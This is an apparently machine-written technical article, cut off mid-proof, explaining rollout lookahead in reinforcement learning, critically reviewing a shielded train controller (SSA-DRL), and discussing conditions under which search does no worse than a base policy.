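# Choosing safe actions by simulating a learned policy: when rollout lookahead helps and when it misleads

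## What it means to look ahead with a policy

Rollout lookahead uses a simulator to choose actions. An agent (any program that acts in an environment to achieve something) starts with a policy, a rule that gives it an action for every situation. Before acting, it tries each available action in the simulator, uses the policy to choose the actions that follow, and takes the action with the best simulated results. If some outcomes are unacceptable, such as a collision or a train exceeding its speed limit, the agent can also reject actions that lead to them. Researchers have built versions of the method for board games, scheduling, trains, cars and robots.

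Rollout lookahead comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn from rewards which actions to take, and from dynamic programming, the older mathematics of decisions made in stages. The two fields share a small set of terms.

### States, actions and values

*How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (Zhao, 2023) gives a train example that shows how the terms relate. The train runs along a section of track with a single speed limit of 120 km/h. Its controller can accelerate, coast or brake. It must keep the speed between 1 and 119 km/h, and it may not switch directly between accelerating and braking.

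The *state* describes the present situation. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the state and action together must contain enough information to predict the next state and reward. For the train, the state must include at least the position, the speed, the last command and the time left on the timetable. The *action* is the command. The *reward* is a number that the controller receives after each step. The designer decides what goes into it, for example punctuality, energy use and passenger comfort, and whether speeding reduces it.

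The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts in full. Delayed by one more step, it counts as 9, and delayed by ten more steps, it counts as about 3.5.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. It may be a large neural network or a few lines of hand-written code. The *base policy* is the one that the agent has before any search, and the one that its simulations follow. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

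$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots \mid S_0=s\right]$$

$$q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a\right]$$

The *state value* v is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π throughout. The *action value* q is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whether or not π would choose it, and follows π from then on. Suppose the train is travelling at 115 km/h, the base policy would coast, and v is 10. If q for braking is 6, then braking once before returning control to the base policy lowers the expected return by 4.

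### The basic procedure

Rollout lookahead estimates q for every action and takes the largest. Tesauro and Galperin (1996, posted online in 2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, set it out for backgammon, and the steps are the same elsewhere:

1. Take one *candidate action*, an action under consideration for the present moment, and apply it in the simulator from the current state.
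2. Let the base policy choose every later action for H steps, or until the task ends. One simulated future of this kind is a *rollout*.
3. Add up the discounted rewards. If the rollout stopped early, add a *leaf value*, an estimate of everything that would happen afterwards.
4. Repeat N times and average, then do the same for the other candidate actions.
5. Take the action with the highest average in the real world, observe the state that results, and start again.

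In symbols, with u for the leaf value and i for the number of the rollout, the estimate is

$$\hat q(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^kR^{(i)}_{k+1}+\gamma^Hu\big(S^{(i)}_H\big)\right]$$

If neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, one rollout per action is enough. Otherwise, averaging over rollouts can take a lot of computation. Tesauro and Galperin estimate how much for backgammon. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and the good ones often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more rollouts per move. Dropping moves once they are clearly worse than the best move so far, or practically equal to it, reduces the total to several tens of thousands of rollouts. Each rollout needs 25 to 30 decisions from the base policy, so choosing one real move takes about a million simulated ones.

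Inside each rollout, the agent departs from the base policy only once, at the start. When acting, it searches again at the next state (step 5) and may depart again, so its actual behaviour can differ from every future it simulated. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this behaviour the rollout policy. If the action values are exact, the standard policy improvement argument shows that the rollout policy's expected cost from any state is no higher than the base policy's.

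### What it is not

An agent that acts on its policy alone consults the policy once per decision and simulates nothing. This is fast, but the agent acts on any mistake the policy makes. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, uses search rather than directly playing the moves its trained network proposes, and that it plays much better this way than the network does by itself.

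Full tree search tries every action at every future step, so with B actions per step and a depth of D steps, its work grows as B to the power D. Rollouts need about N × B × D simulated steps. *Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2010) illustrates the trade-off with a puzzle. A path forks in two at each of K stages, some branches are blocked, and the task is to get from the root to the far end. A greedy rule takes any open branch it finds, which needs about K steps but often leads to a dead end. Exhaustive search always finds a way through if there is one, but its work grows as K × 2^K. Rollout lookahead runs the greedy rule from both sides of each open fork before choosing. Its work grows as K², and on random puzzles its chance of success is larger than the greedy rule's by a factor that grows in proportion to K. For 20 stages, these growth rates give roughly 20 for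 the greedy rule, 400 for rollout lookahead and 21 million for exhaustive search.

Monte Carlo tree search lies between plain rollouts and exhaustive search. Tomov, Lee and colleagues used it to drive cars on public roads around Las Vegas, and their paper *TreeIRL* (2025) describes a four-step loop that grows a *lookahead tree* (the simulated futures drawn as branches from the current state). The program walks down the tree built so far, balancing promising actions against little-tried ones. It adds a new state at the bottom and estimates the return from there with either a learned value function or a rollout. Then it updates the estimates for every action on the path back up. Results from earlier simulations thus guide later ones, and the program can find a good second or third action as well as a good first one. A plain rollout search has a much thinner tree. *The Choice Function Framework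 for Online Policy Improvement* (Issakkimuthu, Fern and Tadepalli, 2019) describes it as having all actions at the root and only the base policy's action at each node below.

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a deterministic world the agent doesn't need to observe the state along the way, because the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows. When outcomes are random, observing the state can matter. In *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems*, Bertsekas and Castanon (1998) consider a quiz in which each question has its own prize and its own probability of a correct answer, and the first mistake ends the game. A fixed order of questions can still be optimal here, because there is nothing left to decide after a mistake. But if the contestant can also lose turns at random, the best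 next question may depend on which turns were lost, and a fixed order can't adjust to that.

Model predictive control, a common engineering method, deals with part of the problem. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) describes the controller as optimising up to a certain depth, executing the best action and then planning again from the next state. Replanning lets the controller respond to surprises in real operation. But if the plan inside the simulator is a fixed sequence of actions, it doesn't respond to surprises during the simulation, so a simulated train that picks up unexpected speed on a wet downhill stretch carries on with its scheduled commands. In a rollout, the base policy chooses each action from the simulated state, including the train's speed, so it can brake.

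### Where it came from

Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, described "Rollouts" that played a position to the end many times, with a learned evaluation function choosing the moves for both sides. The resulting player beat the original one in 75% of games. Galperin also warned that a proof of improvement would be hard to find, because an evaluation function that systematically overlooks some strategy will overlook it in the simulations too. (Bertsekas's 2024 paper credits Tesauro with coining the name in 1996. Galperin's abstract is two years older, and Tesauro and Galperin present the word as backgammon jargon.)

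In the 1996 experiments, rollouts improved every backgammon player tested, from random to very strong. One simple network lost an average of 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, the leading backgammon program of the time, on its most basic setting. With rollouts, the network lost only 0.01 points per game, taking 5 seconds per move on 32 supercomputer processors. A player with a bad base policy was still bad with rollouts. They cut the random player's average loss from 0.330 to 0.131 points per decision, which is still more than three times the simple network's loss without any search (0.040).

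Bertsekas and co-authors applied the idea to scheduling. On hard 20-question versions of the quiz, Bertsekas and Castanon found that a greedy rule earned 41% of the best possible reward. One-step rollouts based on the same rule earned 75%, and a selective two-step version 81%.

### Two meanings of "safe"

"Safety" has two meanings in this field, so some researchers would describe those results as being about safety even though none of them concerns danger.

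In control engineering and robotics, an action or policy is safe if it keeps the system out of forbidden states, or keeps risk or cost within a stated limit. We call this *constraint-safe*. Zhao's train is constraint-safe as long as it stays under the limit, no matter how late it arrives.

Issakkimuthu and colleagues call a search procedure π-safe if the policy π′ it produces satisfies v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s. This is a *no-worse guarantee* relative to the base policy π. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) similarly uses "safe" for a policy learned from a fixed batch of data that is guaranteed to improve on the baseline. Under both definitions, accidents matter only to the extent that they lower the return.

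The example of the train at 115 km/h shows how much the two can differ. The numbers are invented, and the reward includes punctuality and energy but not speeding.

| Candidate action | Highest speed afterwards | Action value | Constraint-safe? | No worse than the base policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast (the base policy's choice) | 114 km/h | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Brake | 105 km/h | 6 | Yes | No |
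| Accelerate | 122 km/h | 12 | No | Yes |

The no-worse guarantee applies to a whole policy. A single action passes the corresponding test if its q is at least v, which is 10 here. Braking fails this test even though it respects the speed limit. A plain rollout search would choose accelerating, which passes the test but breaks the limit.

Subtracting a penalty for speeding helps only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 5 lowers the score for accelerating to 7, which is below the score for coasting, but a penalty of 1 lowers it only to 11, and the train still speeds. Zhao objects to penalties because the designer learns whether the weight was right only after several simulations. A guarantee that the search will do no worse than the base policy doesn't help much either if the base policy itself speeds, because the search can match that policy's return and speed just as often.

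The opposite failure occurs in robotics. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) worked with a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one episode, which they selected as an illustration, the robot had to find an apple. The network alone failed, with a safety cost of 23. Their proposed method reached the apple at a cost of 11. A method that checked only the safety margin of the next move stopped early without reaching the apple, but its cost was only 3, so it would rank best on safety cost alone.

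### Four things the search relies on

A rollout search for safe actions needs a simulator, a policy to follow, a safety check and a leaf value. An error in any of them can change which action ranks highest.

Tesauro and Galperin name a simulator as the main requirement for looking ahead. Backgammon is easy to simulate because the rules are exact and the odds of the dice are known. A train simulator has to approximate brakes and gradients, and some robots rely on a *world model*, a simulator learned from data. Nguyen and colleagues caution that simulated futures take a lot of computation to generate and are only as reliable as the dynamics model that produces them.

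The policy can be anything that returns an action, but it has to be fast. The simple backgammon networks took about 0.2 milliseconds per move. Larger networks were at least 100 times slower, too slow to play games out to the end in real time. The policy's skill also matters, because an action that works only with expert follow-up will score badly if the base policy cannot play that follow-up.

The safety check determines which simulated futures are unacceptable. Zhao writes it as a logical formula that requires the speed to stay above 1 and below 119 km/h. The formula is used in a *shield*, a component that replaces any action that would break the rule.

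The leaf value makes short rollouts possible. Tesauro and Galperin stopped their larger networks' rollouts after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the final position as the leaf value. This was at least ten times faster than playing to the end. For the largest network, average loss per decision fell from 0.0120 points to 0.0018, but they advise some suspicion of that figure because the same network had generated the data used for grading. They also suspect that such estimates are biased, which matters more when safety is at stake. If the simulation stops just before a lower speed limit begins, and the leaf value doesn't account for that limit, accelerating will look like the train's best action.

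## A complete example: a train controller that searches for a safe action

Zhao proposed a train controller in a November 2023 preprint, revised in January 2024. The controller has a simulator, a policy and a shield, but no leaf value. The journal version, *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025), describes the same design under its full name, Shield-Searching-Additional-DRL (SSA-DRL). DRL stands for deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network.

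Automatic metro trains have one system that drives the train and an independent protection system that intervenes if the train goes too fast. Zhao wanted a learned driver that would trigger the protection system as little as possible.

SSA-DRL contains two policy networks. The first is the base policy, trained with one of two standard learning algorithms, DDPG or SAC. Both algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that estimates action values. The second, the *additional actor*, learns by copying the commands from the best complete trips so far. Zhao added it because a policy never learns to avoid mistakes that the shield always corrects.

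The state consists of the train's position, speed and running time. The action is a number between −1 and 1, where negative numbers brake and positive numbers apply traction. The reward is the negative of the sum of three terms: energy use (minus the energy the brakes recover), a penalty of 10 for an abrupt change in acceleration, and a penalty for poor timekeeping. During the trip, the timekeeping penalty depends on how far the train's speed is from the average speed for the section; the difference from the timetable counts only on arrival. The reward has no penalty for speeding because the shield handles it.

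### From a rejected command to a safe one

The controller searches only when the shield rejects a command. It then works as follows:

1. The base policy proposes a command. If the shield accepts it, the train executes it and there is no search.
2. If the shield rejects the command, it supplies a set of safe ones. These are the candidate actions.
3. The simulator applies each candidate action to the current state, which gives one new state per candidate.
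4. In each new state, the base policy proposes up to W continuations. The shield checks these as well, but it doesn't replace the ones it rejects. Only the accepted continuations become new nodes in the tree.
5. The same thing happens at every new node until the tree reaches its final depth. The program then deletes all branches that ended early.
6. Scores pass from the bottom of the tree to the top.
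7. The train executes the candidate action with the highest score.

The score of a node is its *backed-up return*, which combines its own reward with the scores of the nodes below it. Writing ρ(n) for the reward on the simulated step that leads to node n, and C(n) for the surviving children of n, Zhao's rule is

$$r(n)=\begin{cases}\rho(n) & \text{if } n \text{ is at the final depth}\\[4pt] \rho(n)+0.9\times\dfrac{1}{|C(n)|}\displaystyle\sum_{c\in C(n)}r(c) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

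The final depth is the next step at which training updates the policy network, because an update would change the policy the tree follows. Updates come every five steps, so the tree is one to five steps deep.

The shield checks more than the next speed reading. It accepts a command only if the resulting state is "winning" in what logicians call a safety game, meaning that the controller can keep obeying the rules from there.

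The preprint omits some details that affect how much computation a search needs. The set of safe commands is obvious when there are only three commands (accelerate, coast and brake), but in the tests a command can be any number between −1 and 1, and Zhao doesn't explain how the shield reduces that range to a finite list. Zhao also doesn't give a value for W. With ten safe commands, W = 3 and a depth of five, the simulator may have to run 10 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 1,210 steps to replace one command.

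The W continuations also need to differ from each other. SAC learns a stochastic policy, so sampling it repeatedly in the same state can produce different actions. DDPG's policy is deterministic, so all W branches would be identical without the random noise that training adds to its commands.

Zhao describes the method as a compromise between Monte Carlo tree search and exhaustive search. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, it doesn't run more simulations of the candidates that look promising. It searches a wider tree than a plain rollout search does, but searches less often. It never looks for an alternative to a command that passes the safety check, even if the command wastes energy or makes the train late.

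### The braking example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. The base policy proposes accelerating, but the shield rejects this and offers coasting and braking instead. The next policy update is two steps away, so the tree has two levels, and W is 2.

Coasting gives an immediate reward of −2. The policy then proposes two continuations, worth −1 and −5, and the shield accepts both. Braking gives an immediate reward of −3. The policy again proposes two continuations, but the shield accepts only one, which is worth −1.

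| Candidate action | Own reward | Surviving children | Mean of children | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | −2 | −1 and −5 | −3 | −2 + 0.9 × (−3) = −4.7 |
| Brake | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −3.9 |

All the rewards are negative, so the best score is the one closest to zero, and the train brakes. A controller using only the immediate reward would have coasted. Braking scores better because the average reward at the next step is closer to zero, although that average covers only one child because the calculation excludes the rejected continuation.

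### Tests on Chengdu line 17

Zhao tested SSA-DRL in a simulation of line 17 of the Chengdu metro, on eight stretches of track in both directions, sixteen sections in all. The simulated train weighed 337.8 tonnes and could accelerate or brake at up to 1.2 m/s².

The train never exceeded the speed limit in any section, with either learning algorithm. The shield alone can explain this, because it blocks commands that lead to speeding however the controller picks the replacement. A much cruder choice among the safe commands should also have produced zero overspeeds.

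The number of times the shield had to step in says more about the rest of the design. Zhao compared SSA-DRL with "Shield-DRL", the same learning algorithms with a shield but without the search tree or the additional actor. Interventions fell in every section, by 2.06% to 80.84% during training and by 1.06% to 100% in operation after training. The extreme cases, as average interventions per trip, were these:

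| Phase | Section and algorithm | Shield-DRL | SSA-DRL | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 up, SAC | 24.69 | 24.18 | 2.06% |
| Training | 2 down, SAC | 62.75 | 12.02 | 80.84% |
| Operation | 6 down, DDPG | 18.80 | 18.60 | 1.06% |
| Operation | 1 up, SAC | 31.24 | 0.00 | 100% |

The largest and smallest percentages in the table match the counts beside them, but a few of the others don't. For section 1 down with DDPG, interventions in training fell from 31.90 to 6.60, or by 79%, but the printed figure is 23.31%.

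Punctuality was less impressive. Zhao allows a margin of 30 seconds around the timetable. In the fuller version of the preprint, 30 of the 32 average running times (16 sections, two algorithms) are longer than scheduled, and 5 fall outside the margin. The worst is section 1 up with SAC, where the train took 135.66 seconds on average against a scheduled 86.

The shorter version of the preprint has better times. In it, Zhao gives 96.55 seconds for the same section and algorithm, and only two of the 32 averages miss the margin. But the energy use for that section is identical in both versions, at 29.38 kWh with a standard deviation of 1.12. A train that takes 39 seconds longer over the same track is unlikely to use exactly the same energy, so the running times and energy figures warrant some caution.

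The energy savings are also hard to interpret. In 31 of the 32 cases, the simulated train used less energy than the real service. But Zhao had no data on how much energy the real trains recovered when braking, so the simulated figures include recovered energy and the real ones don't. Running late probably also lowered the simulated train's energy use, because a slower train generally needs less energy.

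Zhao reports that choosing a command mostly took less than 20 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and most often less than 5, well under a train's usual control cycle of 200 milliseconds. These figures combine decisions that needed a search with those that didn't. When the shield accepts the policy's command, the controller needs only one pass through a neural network. It searches only after a rejection, and most decisions in operation needed no search. A controller with a fixed deadline must meet it even on its slowest decisions, but Zhao gives no separate times for searches.

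Another test altered the train's commands at random. Each command had a 10% to 50% chance of changing, and the maximum change ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. The disturbed speed profiles had correlations above 0.985 with the original ones, which suggests that the train's general pattern of speeding up and slowing down survives the disturbance. This is weak evidence about safety, because correlation ignores constant differences. A train that ran 5 km/h too fast for the whole trip would have a correlation of 1 with the original.

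### How long "long-term" is

The tree covers at most five steps, and sometimes only one, although Zhao describes the chosen command as the one with the highest long-term reward. For the seven sections used in a further test, Zhao lists maximum trip lengths of 49 to 208 steps, so five steps cover about a tenth of the shortest of these maximums and a fortieth of the longest.

A leaf value would normally make up for this, but SSA-DRL scores a node at the final depth by its own reward alone and counts everything after it as zero. The omission matters most for punctuality. On arrival, the controller receives a penalty of 15 times the difference between the actual and scheduled running times, but this penalty can enter the tree only when the train is within five steps of the station. Until then, the search relies on the penalty for deviating from the average speed, which is only a rough guide to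 whether the train will arrive on time.

The short horizon also weakens Zhao's proof that the search does no worse than the base policy, which Zhao concedes is "not very rigorous".

The discount factor shortens the horizon further, because it is 0.9 in the tree but 0.99 in training. This doesn't change the choice in the braking example, where coasting would score −4.97 and braking −3.99 with a factor of 0.99, but it can in a deeper tree. Suppose one safe command earns 3 less reward than another now but 4 more four steps later, and the two are otherwise equal. The later gain is worth 3.84 with a factor of 0.99, which outweighs the initial loss, but only 2.62 with 0.9, so the search chooses the other command. The search then optimizes a slightly different objective from the policy it is supposed to help. Zhao gives no reason for using two values.

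A different design from the following year avoids both problems. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also start a search when a safety check rejects the policy's action. Their planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^iR(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^nQ(s_n,a_n)$$

subject to the condition that a *fallback policy*, a trusted controller that brings the system to safety, could still take over along the way. Q is the learned action value. It serves as the leaf value, and a single discount factor γ applies throughout.

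One of their illustrations shows what the leaf value adds. An agent can pass an obstacle on the left or right, and the two routes earn about the same reward within the planning horizon. Beyond the horizon, the right route runs through a puddle that lowers the reward. Q reflects the puddle, so the planner goes left. SSA-DRL's scoring would give the two routes nearly the same score.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the return lost by taking the planner's recovery actions instead of the best possible ones shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. On 13 benchmark tasks, they mainly compared their method with an older one that hands control to a fixed fallback policy, which might stop the agent in front of an obstacle. The new method used the shield 76% less often and earned 29% higher returns. These gains don't show how much the leaf value contributes by itself, because the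 older method has no planner. The policy also learned from the planner's actions during training, so part of the gain may come from a better policy.

Zhao could easily have added a leaf value, because DDPG and SAC both train a critic that already estimates the reward after the tree ends. The critic's errors would then have affected the choice of command, but counting the rest of the trip as zero also introduces an error, usually a large one.

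### Whether the search tree caused the improvement

SSA-DRL differs from Shield-DRL in two ways, the search tree and the additional actor. Zhao also compared both with the learning algorithms alone. SSA-DRL earned the highest rewards in most sections, followed by Shield-DRL. None of the tests removes only the tree or only the additional actor. One experiment varied the additional actor, but only by trying six alternative network sizes.

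The training results come closest to isolating the effect of the tree search, because only the base policy and the search choose commands during training, while the additional actor learns in the background. The 2% to 81% fall in interventions in this phase is therefore some evidence that the search helps. The search could reduce interventions by steering the train into states where the policy's next commands are safe, or by giving the policy better experience to learn from. But Zhao doesn't explain how Shield-DRL picks a replacement from the safe commands. If it picks badly, a simple rule might have done as well as the search.

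After training, the additional actor replaces the base policy, and shield interventions fall the most at this stage. On section 3 down with SAC, for example, the shield intervened about 104 times per trip with Shield-DRL and 0.04 times with SSA-DRL. Zhao ran 50 trips, so the SSA-DRL shield intervened about twice in total. The search runs only after the shield intervenes, so it also ran about twice. Almost all of the improvement must therefore come from the additional actor, though the search may have contributed indirectly by improving the trips that the actor learned to copy. With DDPG, the search ran more often because there were up to 27.4 interventions per trip.

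Fewer interventions may also mean a slower train, because a train that stays far below the speed limit rarely triggers the shield. This happened when Zhao tested whether trained networks work on unfamiliar track. A SAC network trained on section 8 down needed no interventions on any of the other seven sections in that direction, but it took 391 seconds on section 2, where the timetable allows 204, and 500 seconds on section 3, where the timetable allows 259. A DDPG network trained on section 8 up did need the shield on section 3, and took 1,147 seconds when the timetable allows 276.

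The main experiment may have the same problem, since most of its trains also ran late. Readers can't check this because Zhao doesn't report the running times for Shield-DRL. To measure the effect of the tree itself, Zhao could have kept the additional actor, replaced the search with a simple rule, such as choosing the safe command closest to the rejected one, and compared interventions, running times and rewards.

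## Which branches to expand so the search does no worse than the policy

Zhao's proof relies on the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about replacing one policy with another. The theorem applies to plain rollouts with exact action values, but not to Zhao's search. The theorem's proof shows why, and also shows which branches a search must keep to guarantee that it does no worse than the policy.

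### The policy improvement theorem

Let π be the base policy and π′ a new policy, which takes the action π′(s) in state s. Suppose that in every state, taking the new policy's action once and then following the base policy is at least as good as following the base policy from the start:

$$q_\pi(s,\pi'(s))\ge v_\pi(s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

Then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state, so the new policy is at least as good everywhere. The proof hands decisions over to the new policy one at a time:

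$$\begin{aligned}
v_\pi(s)&\le q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) &&(1)\\
&=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma v_\pi(S_1)\right] &&(2)\\
&\le\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma q_\pi(S_1,\pi'(S_1))\right] &&(3)\\
&=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2v_\pi(S_2)\right] &&(4)\\
&\le\dots\le\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_n+\gamma^nv_\pi(S_n)\right] &&(5)\\
&\longrightarrow v_{\pi'}(s)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty &&(6)
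\end{aligned}$$

- Line 1 is the assumption for the current state.
- Line 2 is the definition of q: one reward, then the base policy's value from the next state.
- Line 3 is the assumption again, now for the next state. The agent could end up in any state, so the assumption has to hold in all of them.
- Line 4 is the definition of q again. The new policy has now made two decisions.
- Line 5 repeats the last two steps until the new policy has made n decisions.
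- In line 6, the last term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. What remains is the new policy's own return.

A rollout search takes the candidate action with the largest q. One of the candidates is the base policy's own action, whose q is v, so the largest q can't be below v. The assumption therefore holds in every state, and the search is guaranteed to do no worse than the base policy. For tasks with a fixed number of stages, Bertsekas proves the same result by working backwards from the last stage, which requires no discount factor.

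Tracking the differences instead of writing ≤ also gives the size of the improvement:

$$v_{\pi'}(s)-v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(q_\pi(S_t,\pi'(S_t))-v_\pi(S_t)\big)\right]$$

Each decision adds the q of the chosen action minus v to the search's total gain over the policy. If the search sometimes picks an action with q below v, those losses reduce the total and can make it negative.

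### What the proof requires

The simulator must be correct. Lines 2 and 4 average over the states that actually follow an action, so a simulator that overestimates how well a train brakes on wet rails gives the wrong q.

The action values must be exact. If each estimate can be off by up to ε, the search may overrate one action by ε and underrate the base policy's action by ε, and so choose an action that is 2ε worse. By the formula above, the total loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2018) study rollouts limited in number and length in *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*. By their formula, rollouts of 44 steps keep the error caused by stopping early below 0.1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. They conclude that no finite computation can guarantee an improvement in every state of a continuous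 state space, because the differences in value between actions become arbitrarily small near the boundaries where the best action changes.

Finally, the base policy's action must be among the candidates. Without it, even the largest q may be below v.

The guarantee holds even if the base policy is poor. The search can leave out any action except the base policy's own without losing the guarantee, though it may miss improvements. Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, describe a "simplified rollout" for generating likely word sequences, which tries only the most probable next words. Their base policy always takes the most probable word, so the search always includes its choice.

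Bertsekas uses the same freedom when several agents act at once. In one example, a team of spiders chases a fly on a grid, and each spider has up to five moves. Ten spiders have about 9.8 million joint moves. If the spiders choose one after another, each assuming that those still to choose will follow the base policy, the search has to evaluate only 50 moves. The guarantee still holds because each spider's base move is among its options. But this smaller search can miss an improvement that requires two spiders to change their moves together.

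### When a shield forbids the base policy's action

Zhao applies the theorem to a state where the shield has just rejected the base policy's command, and calls the inequality q ≥ v "obvious". The inequality is guaranteed only if the search can choose that command, as it can in a plain rollout search, so it may not hold here.

Suppose the action values are the same invented ones as before (12 for accelerating, 10 for coasting and 6 for braking), but the base policy chooses to accelerate, so v is 12. The shield forbids accelerating, so the search picks coasting, the best safe command, and the expected return is 2 lower than the base policy's. A deeper tree would not solve this problem, which could happen often with Zhao's train because, without a penalty for speeding, a forbidden command may well earn the most.

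The search loses the 2 points because it has to obey the speed limit, so the loss is no argument against the shield. A policy that speeds is therefore the wrong baseline. The search needs a base policy that also satisfies the constraint. Bertsekas's version of the theorem already allows each state its own set of permitted actions, provided the base policy chooses from that set.

For the train, a designer could add a fixed rule that replaces any command the shield rejects with the closest safe one. The policy network, shield and rule together form a constraint-safe policy. If the rollouts follow this combined policy and its command is always among the candidates, the theorem applies, and a search with exact values earns at least as much as the combined policy. The search may still earn less than the network would without the shield.

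Some constraints apply to the whole trip, such as a limit on total energy use. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (Bertsekas, 2020) handles these for deterministic problems. The algorithm tries each action, lets the base rule complete the trip, and discards trips that violate a constraint. It then takes the first step of the lowest-cost trip left. This is guaranteed to work if the base rule's original plan satisfies the constraints and the rule is *sequentially consistent*, meaning that if it restarts partway through its own plan, it produces the rest of the same plan. The current plan is then always among the options, so the search always has a permitted action, and the final trip's cost is no higher than the original plan's.

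If the base rule produces a different plan when restarted, the search can be left with no permitted action. Bertsekas's *fortified rollout* addresses this by storing the best complete plan found so far and following it unless the search finds one at least as good. The method doesn't extend easily to random outcomes, because checking a constraint over every possible future is hard. *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021), on choosing expensive experiments with a limited budget, likewise restricts its no-worse guarantee to experiments with deterministic costs.

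*Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) gives forbidden actions an infinite cost and requires each simulated plan to end in a set of states that the base policy never leaves. One recorded run that obeys the constraints is enough to form such a set. The search can then leave that run for a few steps if it returns to one of the recorded states. The paper proves that the search never runs out of permitted actions when it starts from a state where such a plan exists, and that its cost is no higher than the base policy's when it starts from a recorded state.

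### A larger tree can do worse

A plain rollout departs from the base policy only at its first step. Issakkimuthu and colleagues show that allowing departures at later steps as well can remove the guarantee that the search does no worse than the base policy, even if the simulator is perfect, the leaf values are exact and every node includes the base policy's action.

They describe a search by its *choice function*, written ψ. For each node n of the lookahead tree, ψ(n) is the set of actions that the search tries there. It can depend on the whole path from the root to the node as well as on the node's state s. The search prunes (leaves out) all other actions, and an empty set makes the node a leaf. The backed-up return of a node is

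$$V(n)=\begin{cases}u(s) & \text{if } \psi(n) \text{ is empty}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\max_{a\in\psi(n)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(n,a,s')\Big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here u is the leaf value, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and (n, a, s′) is the node that this step leads to. The rule uses the best child, while Zhao's uses the average.

The following game simplifies their counterexample but keeps its large reward of 600 and its fall in value from 10 to 0. It has two states, A and C, and a discount factor of 0.9.

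- In state A, action a pays nothing and returns to A. Action b pays 10 and ends the game. Action c pays nothing and leads to C.
- In state C, action b pays nothing and ends the game. Action c pays 600 and ends the game.

The base policy always plays b, so its value is 10 in state A and 0 in state C. From A, the search builds a tree up to three steps deep, with b included at every node. But it prunes unevenly. It tries only b in C if it got there by playing c directly from A, but tries both b and c if it played a first and then c.

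| First action | Best continuation in the tree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | c, then c | 0.9 × 0.9 × 600 = 486 |
| b | none (the game ends) | 10 |
| c | b | 0 |

The agent plays a and is back in A. It builds the same tree, gets the same scores and plays a again, and so on forever. Its return is 0, whereas the base policy would have earned 10.

Plain rollouts would have avoided this. They score a at 9 (a delay of one step, then the base policy's 10), b at 10 and c at 0, so the agent would have played b. An unpruned tree would also have worked, because playing c twice is worth 540, more than the 486 for a. Only the pruned tree fails, because it scores a highly for a continuation that the agent never carries out.

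### Two sufficient conditions

Issakkimuthu and colleagues prove that two conditions on the choice function rule out such failures, given a perfect simulator and exact leaf values.

- **Consistency:** the search tries the base policy's action at every node that isn't a leaf.
- **Monotonicity:** the search never tries an action deeper in the tree that it would exclude nearer the root. Issakkimuthu and colleagues define this by removing the first step from a path. The actions available at the end of the shortened path must include all those available at the end of the full path.

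The game above violates monotonicity. After the path "a, then c", the search tries b and c, but without the first step, after just "c", it tries only b.

The shortened path matters because, once the agent has played a, the rest of its plan starts from the root of a new tree. Monotonicity ensures that the new tree still contains those remaining steps.

The proof has a similar structure to that of the policy improvement theorem. Let W(s) be the score at the root when the agent searches from state s, and let π′ be the policy of always searching. Consistency gives W(s) ≥ v_π(s), because the tree contains the branches on which the base policy makes every decision, and with exact leaf values these are worth exactly v_π(s). Monotonicity gives

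$$W(s)\le\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma W(S_1)\right]$$

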